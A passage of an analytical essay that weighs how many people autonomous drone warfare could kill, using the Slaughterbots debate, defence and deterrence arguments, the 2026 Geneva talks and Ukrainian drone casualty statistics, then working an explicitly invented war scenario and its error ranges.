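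Other scenarios reach catastrophe faster by adding more weapons. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a "60-Second War" in which the United States and China compete over Taiwan and advanced AI, and develop biological weapons, drone swarms and new nuclear weapons. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan then sets off a global war worse than a nuclear one. Martin rates war as the biggest threat from the misuse of AI, but considers autonomous drones a less immediate danger than biological weapons and cyberattacks. Martin acknowledges that these ratings come from intuition.

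In the four-stage war, hunger and disease could kill far more people than drones do. Missiles or bombers could also destroy the power stations and ports, so autonomy would matter most if it let the attacks continue after pilots, aircraft and expensive missiles had run out.

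## What stands in the way of killing on that scale?

Defences, the threat of retaliation and a lack of motive make it less likely that a government would kill hundreds of millions of people with drones. Specialists have argued since 2017 about how much protection these provide, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have tested many of their claims.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the short film *Slaughterbots* at a UN meeting in Geneva. In the film, an arms company shows off a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell told Crowder (2017) that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can launch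 as many as it wants.

Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, answered a month later. Scharre's article, which opens in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film good propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the main objections. Scharre agreed that the technology existed but thought the film relied on four doubtful assumptions:

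- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and several co-authors replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reprints long extracts.

On mass production, the reply was that factories were already making small drones designed to kill people, and that an arms race would make them cheaper and far more numerous. The numbers have grown. Horowitz and Kahn write in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each made between tens of thousands and millions of drones a year since 2022. But they made them mainly to fight armies and destroy infrastructure. About three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons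 systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be openly developing the drones shown in the film. There is still no public evidence that any government has stockpiled such drones to kill civilians.

Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Russell and colleagues replied that in the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties. Ukraine has done much better against long-range drones. Horowitz and Kahn report that defenders can often shoot down up to 80 percent of them. But soldiers near the front have jammers, nets and guns to use against small drones, and drones still cause most of the casualties.

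The Blitz killed roughly 40,000 civilians, or about one per sortie, in a country of nearly 50 million. Britain shot down few of the bombers, but shelters and evacuation kept most people alive, so the Blitz is also a poor example of how weak defences lead to mass death.

Russell and colleagues estimated that autonomous drones would cost less than assault rifles. By their estimate, the Islamic State could have bought millions of them with its 2015 budget of about $2 billion if a black market had existed. Scharre accepted that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons, but he expected governments to keep them from getting better weapons. Maas and colleagues note that armed groups have since used drones against oil pipelines and airports during the Yemen conflict, but no group is known to have attacked a city with thousands of them.

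Russell conceded part of this in the interview with Crowder. A group with a few dozen drones might as well have people pilot them, because autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. A group that wanted that many would almost certainly have to get them from a state that either supplied them or lost control of its own. The danger from terrorists therefore depends largely on what governments build. Scharre has so far been right about governments' motives, but they did soon produce drones in vast numbers, as Russell predicted.

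### Cost and coverage

Horowitz and Kahn compare a $35,000 Iranian drone with the Patriot missile that might shoot it down, which costs about $4 million, more than 110 times as much. Even the Coyote, a cheap American interceptor, costs $125,000 per shot. But the comparison leaves out what the drone would have hit. For a defender, saving a power station or a block of flats full of people is well worth $4 million.

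Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem. By 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported attacks by 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles. The manufacturer of the Patriot interceptor made only about 600 in all of 2025. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) stresses the need for stockpiles that can last months of fighting.

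Even accurate interceptors can't stop a large drone attack if there are too few of them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives the example of a country that makes 1,000 interceptors a month, each with a 95 percent chance of success, while its enemy flies 5,000 drone sorties. The interceptors stop 950 drones, and 4,050 get through. If the country instead made 10,000 cheap interceptors that each worked half the time, it could fire two at every drone and stop three quarters of them, leaving 1,250. Ukraine has moved toward using large numbers of cheap interceptors, with interceptor drones that can cost no more than their targets, and the United States asked for Ukraine's help during the war with Iran.

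A city is much harder to cover than a base. Naval Gazing (2025), a blog on military technology, describes nets as cheap and quite effective, but only for a particular vehicle, target or route. It says that vehicle-mounted systems that shoot down drones protect little beyond the vehicle. If one battery can protect a base two kilometres across, a city 40 kilometres across would need 400 batteries, because it has 400 times the area. Most of them would be too far away to help if the enemy attacked a single district. Russell made a similar point to Crowder about defensive swarms, which would have to be in place almost everywhere that someone might attack.

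Military defences are also hard to use among civilians. Weaver points out in Lawfare, a national security publication, that governments can't spread secret systems over cities or put them in the back of police cars. Automatic systems can also hit the wrong aircraft, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly planes in 2003. That risk is much harder to accept near a civilian airport.

A city has some advantages, since most people can go indoors and many can leave. But to break a siege by drones, defenders would need crews, spare equipment and a plan for clearing the streets, and few cities have prepared for that.

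The balance between drones and defences keeps changing because each side responds to the other's success. Jamming defeats many piloted drones, which gives armies a reason to develop autonomous ones. Defenders, in turn, have a reason to build cheap interceptors because shooting down drones exhausts their stocks of expensive missiles. When Germany fired V-1 flying bombs at London in the summer of 1944, British defences stopped a minority of them at first and most by the end of August. But the British knew roughly where the bombs would come from and could concentrate their guns there. Ukraine's 80 percent likewise comes from one contest between particular drones and defences, and could be far too high or too low for a future war.

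### A simulated battle between swarms

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulations to work out how many drones a defending swarm needs. The attackers fly towards one valuable object while trying to keep their distance from the defenders, which take off from that object to meet them. Every drone shoots at its nearest enemy and is more likely to destroy it at close range. The defenders succeed only if no attacker survives.

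The researchers varied the size of each swarm and the range and rate of fire of its weapons. They found that the result depends mainly on the number of defenders compared with an "effective" number of attackers:

effective attackers ≈ A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

A depends on weapon range. If r is the defenders' range divided by the attackers', A is roughly 5 × e^(−1.8r) when r is at least about 0.6. To succeed, the defenders need about twice as many drones as there are effective attackers.

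The paper gives an example with 50 attackers and two possible kinds of defending drone. By the formula, the defending side would need about 99 drones that fire twice as fast as the attackers but have only two thirds of their range, or about 83 that match the attackers in both respects. In this example, the longer range is worth more than the faster fire. Adding defenders also helps more than increasing their rate of fire. Doubling the number of defenders doubles the number of attackers they can handle, while doubling their rate of fire raises it by only about half.

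The formula fails when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a certain minimum. The attacking swarm then acts as if it were 10 to 100 times larger, and no realistic number of extra defenders can make up for that. Clark and colleagues think this probably happens because the attackers keep their distance, so short-range weapons rarely get close enough to work. The threshold was hard to foresee because each weapon in the model weakens gradually with distance.

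The simulation can't show whether a real city could defend itself. It has one object to protect, and no buildings, weather or civilians. Its distances are in arbitrary units, so the minimum range can't be converted to metres. The defenders also know where the attackers are, whereas finding the drones might be the hardest part of defending a real city. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) notes that research on swarm defence commonly assumes perfect sensing, and *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work that considered only a single attacking drone, detected before it had done any damage.

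The model also counts surviving drones and does not estimate deaths. A few surviving drones would mean complete failure for the defenders of a radar station, but the same few might kill very few people in a city of millions. Clark and colleagues say their analysis applies only to the scenario they simulated, and they leave comparison with real drones to separate research.

### Deterrence and motive

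A government whose drones killed millions of people in a nuclear-armed country would risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities. The same may be true if the victims had a nuclear-armed ally. Unlike the killers in *Slaughterbots*, the attacker couldn't easily hide its identity, because very few states could build so large a force.

Nuclear weapons don't deter every drone attack, however. Ukraine has attacked Russia with drones for years, and Iran attacked Israel and American bases in 2026, without provoking a nuclear response. Nuclear weapons may deter only attacks above some unknown level of destruction. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell argues that drones are especially dangerous because deaths could rise from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without ever crossing a line as obvious as a single nuclear explosion. A government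 might then never find a clear moment to carry out its threat. His example stops at 100,000 casualties, though, and a war that killed 300 million would give governments many more occasions to retaliate. If they used nuclear weapons, they would add to the deaths that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

Governments also have more useful targets for their drones than civilians. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses in Ukraine to small drones, and a drone used on a civilian can't be used on a military target. UN monitors confirmed that short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in Ukraine in October 2026, according to Actualno's *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). CSIS's totals imply 10,000 to 12,000 Ukrainian military casualties a month, averaged over the whole war, and drones now cause most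 of them. Russia therefore seems to use the great majority of its small drones against soldiers. This is only partly a sign of restraint, because many civilians have left the areas these drones can reach. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), in *UN*, report that a UN commission found Russian videos and posts indicating that some attacks on civilians were deliberate.

Leaders may also believe that killing civilians will help them win. Scharre and Russell disagree about much else, but both think that wars end when people can't bear any more death and destruction. Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, argues that the atomic bombs that killed 146,000 people in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki saved lives by ending the war with Japan. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, and the Blitz didn't make Britain give up. But a government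 that expected civilians to give in could start killing them, then continue because they hadn't given in yet. A government that wanted to exterminate a people wouldn't need a military reason.

Officers also tend to prefer weapons they can call back. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people in the US military strongly believe humans should stay in the loop, partly because a person can follow an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war" and a machine might not. In 2017 Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, told Congress it wasn't reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

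This preference may not survive a hard war. Scharre expects militaries to adopt whatever works on the battlefield, and quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Nuclear forces offer a discouraging precedent, because governments built thousands of ballistic missiles for their speed and because they were hard to stop, even though a president can't recall them as he can a bomber.

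### Could drones save lives?

Drones could also make wars less deadly. Machines can replace soldiers, and an army that can hit a single gun with a single drone need not shell the village around it. American and British diplomats have argued similarly in Geneva that automated targeting could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. Russell replies in Issues in Science and Technology that the diplomats assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they have used piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and against more kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more accurate.

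In Ukraine, drones have not kept soldiers out of danger. By Euromaidan Press's figures, Russia's yearly losses roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, as drones came to do much of the killing. Drone pilots can work from a distance, but both armies still keep infantry at the front, where the other side's drones can find them. The rise in losses doesn't prove that drones made the war deadlier overall, because Russia might have lost as many soldiers attacking into heavy artillery fire.

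The evidence on civilians is more favourable to drones, but limited. UN monitors have confirmed 17,994 civilian deaths in Ukraine since February 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct*. That is about 3 percent of all direct deaths if CSIS's estimate of military deaths is right, whereas civilians made up more than half of the dead in the Second World War. But the UN count leaves out deaths that monitors couldn't verify, including many in Mariupol, which Russia besieged and captured in 2022. Civilian deaths were highest that year, before drones dominated the fighting, but mobile fighting through populated areas explains much of the toll.

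Between January and October 2026 the monitors confirmed 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured, 63 percent more casualties than in the same months of 2025. Actualno reports the October figures by weapon, and they suggest that drones have added to heavy bombardment without replacing it.

| Weapon, October 2026 | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
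| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 |

Glide bombs, which are heavy winged bombs that aircraft release from a distance, killed twice as many civilians in October as in September. About 22 percent of glide bomb casualties died, compared with 15 percent of casualties from short-range drones. Replacing every glide bomb with a small drone might therefore save lives, but Russia uses both. In the first three days of December, drone, missile and bomb strikes killed at least 33 people in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026).

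Accuracy also helps an attacker destroy the infrastructure that keeps people alive. A precise drone strike on a power station may kill nobody immediately but still contribute to indirect deaths. Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's energy system in October, and some cities temporarily lost both power and water. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko report that millions of Ukrainians spent weeks of the previous winter without electricity and heating.

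*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* argues that these weapons make war more likely, and that this greatly outweighs any lives they save by replacing soldiers. A rough calculation shows how this could be true. About 130,000 soldiers a year have died in the war in Ukraine. Suppose machines could save them all, but also raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 300 million people by 0.05 percentage points. The extra risk would add an average of 150,000 deaths a year, slightly more than the machines prevented. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of a world war, so we can conclude only that saving soldiers isn't enough to make the weapons safe.

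### The Geneva agreement

On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to start drafting international rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to write the rules and recommend whether they should be legally binding.

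Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The three argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" instead.

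The agreement doesn't ban anything yet, and it leaves open which weapons the rules will cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. It would limit the others to certain targets, places and lengths of time, and require an effective way to switch them off. Castellanos-Jankiewicz found that the draft experts had prepared before the conference doesn't settle who is responsible when a drone loses contact and attacks something that nobody had seen before launch. The draft also places no responsibility on the companies that build the weapons. In 2017 Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even, which now looks too high because a draft isn't due until 2028.

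A binding treaty could help by keeping the weapons scarce, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to kill millions of civilians, since the law already forbids that. Russell points out to Crowder that chemical weapons are simple to make, yet nobody mass-produces them, partly because chemical companies have to check their customers and report large orders. Marks objects that treaties bind only the honourable and that Syria used chemical weapons anyway, but Syria's use was thousands of times smaller in scale than the killing considered here.

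Drones would be harder to control than chemical weapons. Armies want millions of piloted drones, the same factories could make autonomous ones, and an inspector might not be able to tell them apart because the difference can lie in the software. Russell describes a compromise that would avoid some of this difficulty: a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed to kill people and fall below a certain size, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Inspectors could check a drone's weight far more easily than its software, and the great powers could keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell worries that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would appear. The ban would also allow larger drones that can destroy power stations and ports, and in a long war that destruction could kill more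 people than small drones would.

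## How are deaths estimated from the number and effect of the weapons?

If defences and deterrence failed, the death toll of a drone war would depend on how many drones existed and what share of them killed somebody. A bottom-up estimate multiplies such quantities together. The war in Ukraine now provides real values for several of them, though almost all come from attacks on soldiers.

### The formula

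direct deaths = drones built × share aimed at people × share that arrive × deaths per arrival

total deaths = direct deaths × (1 + indirect deaths per direct death)

Suppose an army builds 1,000 drones and aims 300 of them at people. If 100 of the 300 arrive and 50 of those kill one person each, 50 people die directly, or one for every 20 drones built. If two more people die of hunger or disease for every direct death, the total is 150 deaths.

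The number of drones built includes those that sit in warehouses or crash in training. The share aimed at people excludes drones sent against vehicles, buildings or other drones. A drone counts as arriving only if it gets past the defences, finds its target and works. Deaths per arrival can exceed one when a drone hits a crowd, but they are usually below one because many of the people attacked survive.

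### How many drones Ukraine builds

Even the number of drones is hard to establish. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, writes that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, a 900-fold increase that Molloy gives as 900 percent. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) cites independent analysts who estimate 2025 output at roughly 4 million, including naval drones.

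The figures for 2026 differ even more. The same analysts expect 5 to 6 million drones. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports the National Security and Defence Council's estimate that the country's factories could make 8 million FPV drones. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives a figure of 8 to 9 million FPV drones, excluding bombers and interceptors. President Zelenskyy says the country produces 10 million drones a year, but TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* presents that number as production capacity.

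| Ukrainian drones | Per year |
|---|---|
| Used at the front in 2025 | over 2.4 million |
| Built in 2025 | 4–4.5 million |
| Built in 2026, analysts' estimate | 5–6 million |
| FPV drones planned for 2026 | 8–9 million |
| Capacity in 2026, according to Zelenskyy | 10 million |
| Possible output if allies pay, according to a deputy defence minister | 20 million |

The first row comes from Molloy, who reports that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. That comes to more than 2.4 million for the year, a little over half of the 4.5 million that Molloy says were built. The rest may have gone into stocks or training, or one of the two numbers may be wrong. Either way, anyone who multiplies a death rate per drone launched by the number of drones built will get a toll almost twice as high as it should be.

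### Drones per casualty and per death

Ukrainian units recorded 819,737 hits on video in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Nearly 240,000 of these, or 29 percent, were on soldiers. Ukraine therefore launched about 10 drones, and built about 19, for each hit on a soldier.

The figures for June 2026 are better. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones that month and that Ukraine was launching 50 percent more, or about 450,000. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), counts 200,218 verified strikes. The ministry's monthly casualty figures, which ArmyInform published, show that drones killed or seriously wounded 27,072 Russian soldiers in June.

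Estimating deaths from these casualties requires knowing what share of them die, which is disputed. Syrskyi's figures for 2025 imply about 26 percent. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* reports that Zelenskyy, citing intelligence data, has put the share at 62 percent, and senior commanders as high as 70 percent. Some of the difference could be a real change over time. Euromaidan Press estimates that the share has risen every year, from about a quarter in 2022 to two thirds in 2026, but no official statistics exist.

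| Ukraine's drones in June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| FPV drones launched | about 450,000 |
| Verified strikes, all kinds of drone | 200,218 |
| Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded | 27,072 |
| Deaths among them, at 26 to 70 percent | 7,000–19,000 |
| Launches per casualty | about 17 |
| Launches per death | 24–64 |

The uncertainty is greater if deaths are compared with drone production instead. An output of 5 to 10 million drones a year is about 420,000 to 830,000 a month, which gives 22 to 118 drones built for each death. The low end is doubtful because it implies that Ukraine was launching more drones than it built. The two ends differ by a factor of five, even though the figures cover only one army in one month of a war in which officials check video of every strike they count.

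Two omissions could bias these ratios in opposite directions. The number launched covers only FPV drones, while the strikes and casualties include those by reusable bombers. Counting the bombers' launches would raise the number of drones per death. Officials also leave out strikes whose victims nobody filmed, and counting those deaths would lower it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* gives the example of a drone that flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside, a strike that doesn't count if no one records the bodies.

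An outside estimate suggests that the official count may be too low. Forces News' *Drone kills* reports a British defence ministry figure of 415,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured in 2025, with drones now causing as many as 80 percent of casualties. These figures imply up to 332,000 drone casualties, compared with 240,000 recorded hits on soldiers. Both numbers could be right, though, because one hit can wound several people and a strike on a truck can kill the people in it.

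The ratio also isn't constant. In January 2026, Ukraine made 3.6 verified strikes for each Russian casualty from drones. By June it was making 7.4, with almost twice as many strikes but no more casualties. One reason is that drones increasingly attack other drones. Drones were the targets of 32,000 confirmed hits in 2025, or about 4 percent of the total. Between the start of 2026 and 11 August, Ukraine verified more than 260,000 engagements with Russian drones, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026), probably a little over a fifth of all verified strikes in that period. Applying January's ratio to June's strikes would give about twice the actual number of casualties.

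Russia seems to need more drones per casualty than Ukraine does. If drones cause 70 to 80 percent of the 10,000 to 12,000 monthly Ukrainian casualties that CSIS's totals imply, Russia's 301,000 launches in June come to roughly 31 to 43 per casualty, about twice Ukraine's figure. This is a rough comparison because it uses launches from one month and average casualties from the whole war. But some difference is to be expected, because the number of people a drone kills depends a great deal on what they are doing, and Russian soldiers have to cross open ground to attack while Ukrainians are more often under cover.

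### How many drones arrive

Dividing June's verified strikes by the number of FPV drones launched gives an arrival share of 44 percent. This overstates the share for FPV drones because the strikes include those by other kinds of drone. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 34 percent.

Far fewer long-range drones get through. Euromaidan Press projects that Russia will launch 96,700 of them in 2026 and that nearly 10,000, or about 10 percent, will hit something. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a similar finding for Ukrainian attacks by the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute: about one drone in ten reaches a well-defended target in Russia. Many other Russian sites have little or no protection, and Ukraine has become better at finding them. The share of drones that get through can therefore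 vary severalfold depending on where the targets are and who guards them.

These long-range attacks also provide the only real data on what drones do to cities. Russia's projected total averages about 8,000 launches a month. In October 2026, the UN counted 177 Ukrainian civilians killed by long-range missiles and drones, or about one for every 45 drones launched in an average month. Missiles caused some of those deaths, so the number killed per drone was lower. But Russia aims many of its long-range drones at power stations and railways, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people would die in an attack meant to kill as many civilians as possible.

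### One drone for every person

In the most extreme version of the calculation, Turchin estimated the cost of killing everybody. Turchin assumed 10 billion people and one $30 drone per person, for a total of $300 billion. In the formula, this means that every drone is aimed at a person, reaches that person and kills them. Turchin calls this model oversimplified. It leaves out defences, motives and the difficulty of getting drones to people all over the world.

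Even with these generous assumptions, Turchin thought $300 billion was more than a superpower could pay. He set the upper limit for such a weapon at $100 billion, which would require drones to cost $10 each. He thought mass production might eventually lower the price to little more than a dollar per drone.

Drones in Ukraine cost roughly 50 to 100 times Turchin's price. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of the year. Half a year's output is 2.5 to 5 million drones, so the average price is roughly $1,500 to $3,000. This estimate is rough because contracts don't match deliveries exactly and some of the money buys large, expensive aircraft.

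Turchin's assumption that one drone kills one person also doesn't match the war in Ukraine, where even the most lethal rate in the June figures is 24 launches per death. At that rate and $1,500 per drone, killing 8.3 billion people would cost about $300 trillion, which is a thousand times Turchin's figure and more than twice the world's annual economic output. Civilians might be easier to kill than soldiers, and drones would be cheaper if factories made billions of them, but these two effects would have to make up most of that thousandfold difference. This supports Turchin's conclusion that human extinction by drones alone is possible but unlikely.

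Smaller drones might change the costs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they list drone swarms among the weapons that might result. They claim that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

A drone measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, about the size of a very large beetle, takes up 32 cubic centimetres. One for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would take up about 266,000 cubic metres, the volume of a building 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 27 metres high. Some aircraft hangars are larger, so the claim is correct about the space needed.

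However, it doesn't tell us much about danger. Arms-control campaigners commonly estimate that the world's factories make about 12 billion bullets a year, more than one for every person, and these would take up less room than the drones. But to kill that many people, somebody would also have to want to do it, get the weapons to the victims and keep going while people hid and fought back. A drone that finds its own target would remove part of this difficulty, but no one has built an insect-sized drone that can fly across a city, find people and kill them.

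At 22 to 118 drones built per death, a Ukrainian production target of 20 million drones a year would mean between 170,000 and 910,000 deaths a year. A headline about the target could easily become a claim of 20 million deaths a year, which would be the same mistake. That range would be a forecast only if we knew that the war would happen, the factories would meet the target and the army would keep using drones as it does now. For more than 60 years, governments have had enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people and have not used them in war.

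### Evidence on indirect deaths

Ukraine offers little guidance on indirect deaths, because food, medicine and foreign aid have kept reaching most of the country. The best-known figures come from poorer countries. In 2008 the secretariat of the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative on armed violence, reviewed studies of recent conflicts in *Global Burden of Armed Violence*. It found that between 3 and 15 people typically died indirectly for each person who died violently, and suggested 4 as a reasonable average.

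The share of deaths that are indirect varies widely between wars. Surveys after the Kosovo war of 1998–99 found hardly any indirect deaths. In Yemen, the UN Development Programme estimated 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, nearly 60 percent of them indirect. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, the International Rescue Committee estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, more than nine tenths of them from disease and hunger. Critics argued that the Committee had assumed too low a death rate for the years before the war, which would make its estimate too high.

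Later work reuses the figure of four, which can make it look better supported than it is. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had indirectly killed 3.6 to 3.8 million people. The project reached this total largely by multiplying direct deaths by four, the Geneva Declaration's average, so the total isn't separate evidence for that average.

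The ratio of indirect to direct deaths also depends on how accurately direct deaths are counted. Plus' *Global war death toll should be tripled* (2008) describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who compared databases based largely on media reports with surveys that asked people about deaths in their families. Across 12 countries, the surveys found about three times as many violent deaths on average, though they found fewer in some countries, such as Ethiopia and Guatemala. Other researchers disputed the result. The study shows how unreliable the ratio can be, although it didn't count deaths from disease and so isn't evidence that indirect deaths are common. Suppose a war kills 500,000 people and journalists record 100,000 violent deaths. The other 400,000 deaths look indirect, so the ratio seems to be four to one. If 300,000 people actually died violently, only 200,000 deaths were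 indirect, and the ratio is about 0.7 to one.

The Second World War, the largest war on record, also had a low ratio of indirect to direct deaths. By common historical estimates, violence killed 50 to 56 million people, and famine and disease killed another 19 to 28 million, or about one indirect death for every two direct ones. Deliberate extermination and the bombing of cities raised the direct toll, so the low ratio doesn't mean that hunger was rare. A future world war could have a different ratio. More people now live in cities and depend on electricity and on imported food and fertiliser, but the world also grows far more food per person than in 1940.

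A deeper problem with using a multiple is that the ratio of indirect to direct deaths describes a past war better than it predicts a future one. Indirect deaths depend on what a war destroys, which need not rise and fall with the number of people killed by weapons. If half the people in a city escaped the drones by hiding in basements, direct deaths might halve, but indirect deaths wouldn't, because more survivors would need food and water. A strike that destroys a port might kill three dockworkers and leave people hungry on another continent.

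### A worked toll for the four-stage war

This example applies the formula to the invented war that grew from a clash in a disputed strait to a collapse of supplies, using inputs that are also invented. The two powers and their allies lose 5 million people in combat. Together they build 2 billion drones and aim 30 percent of them at civilians. A quarter of those arrive, and a fifth of the ones that arrive kill one person each. Four people die indirectly for each direct death.

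| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drones aimed at civilians | 2 billion × 30% | 600 million |
| Drones that arrive | 600 million × 25% | 150 million |
| Civilians who die directly | 150 million × 20% | 30 million |
| All direct deaths | 30 million + 5 million in combat | 35 million |
| Indirect deaths | 35 million × 4 | 140 million |
| Total | 35 million + 140 million | 175 million |

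Four fifths of the dead in this war die of hunger, disease and lost services, so the result depends heavily on the ratio of indirect to direct deaths, the factor with the weakest evidence. The total is 70 million with one indirect death per direct death and 245 million with six. At the Second World War's ratio of about 0.5, it would be roughly 53 million, fewer than died in that war. Reaching 300 million would take 7.6 indirect deaths per direct death, which is within the Geneva Declaration's range but well above its average.

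Most of the other inputs are fairly close to Ukraine's. In the hypothetical war, 67 drones are built for each civilian killed directly, compared with 22 to 118 in Ukraine. The share of drones that arrive, 25 percent, is between the shares for long-range and short-range drones. The rate of one death for every five arrivals is lower than the 26 to 70 percent of casualties who die in Ukraine, but many people in a city would be behind walls when the drones arrived.

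The number of drones is much harder to believe. If each power made half of them over five years, it would have to build 200 million a year, 20 to 50 times Ukraine's output, depending on the estimate. At Ukrainian prices the whole force would cost $3 to 6 trillion, or $300 to 600 billion a year for each side. The United States already spends more than that on its military, so a superpower fighting for its survival could afford it. Factories can make small electronic devices in such quantities, since the world produces more than a billion smartphones a year, but they do so in peacetime with parts from many countries. In this war, each side would be trying to expand production while the other destroyed its factories and ports.

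The number of combat deaths also seems somewhat low for the number of drones. The 1.4 billion drones not aimed at civilians contribute to just 5 million deaths. At Ukraine's rate they would kill 12 to 64 million soldiers, and the upper end is more than twice the number now on active duty worldwide. The inputs are consistent only if machines have replaced most soldiers at the front and most drones are destroying other drones. The war in Ukraine is moving roughly in that direction, but the mismatch shows how easy it is to choose inputs that each look reasonable and together describe a war that couldn't happen.

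### How errors multiply

The formula has five factors: the number of drones, the share aimed at people, the share that arrive, deaths per arrival, and the multiplier for indirect deaths. Suppose we could give each factor a range that had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, with the top of the range ten times the bottom. A range this wide is reasonable for a war nobody has seen, since even the measured number of drones per death in Ukraine varies by a factor of five.

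If all five errors went the same way, the highest result would be 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 100,000 times the lowest. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some factors will probably turn out higher than expected and others lower. The usual way to combine them is to work with powers of ten. Each range is one power of ten wide. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on this scale, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squares:

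√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

10^2.24 ≈ 170

The 90 percent range for the product therefore spans a factor of about 170, or about 13 in each direction from the middle. In the four-stage war, 30 million civilians die directly, and the indirect deaths that go with them bring that number to 150 million. Dividing and multiplying by 13 gives a range from about 11 million, fewer than died in the First World War, to almost 2 billion, nearly a quarter of humanity.

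The errors probably aren't independent. A government that decided to exterminate a population would aim more drones at civilians and be more likely to block food and aid, so two factors would rise together. If every pair of factors had a fairly modest correlation of 0.3, the top of the range would be about 2,000 times the bottom. Negative correlations would narrow the range. Ukraine's experience in 2026 suggests that an army that launches many more drones may cause fewer casualties with each one, so a high number of drones would tend to come with fewer deaths per drone.

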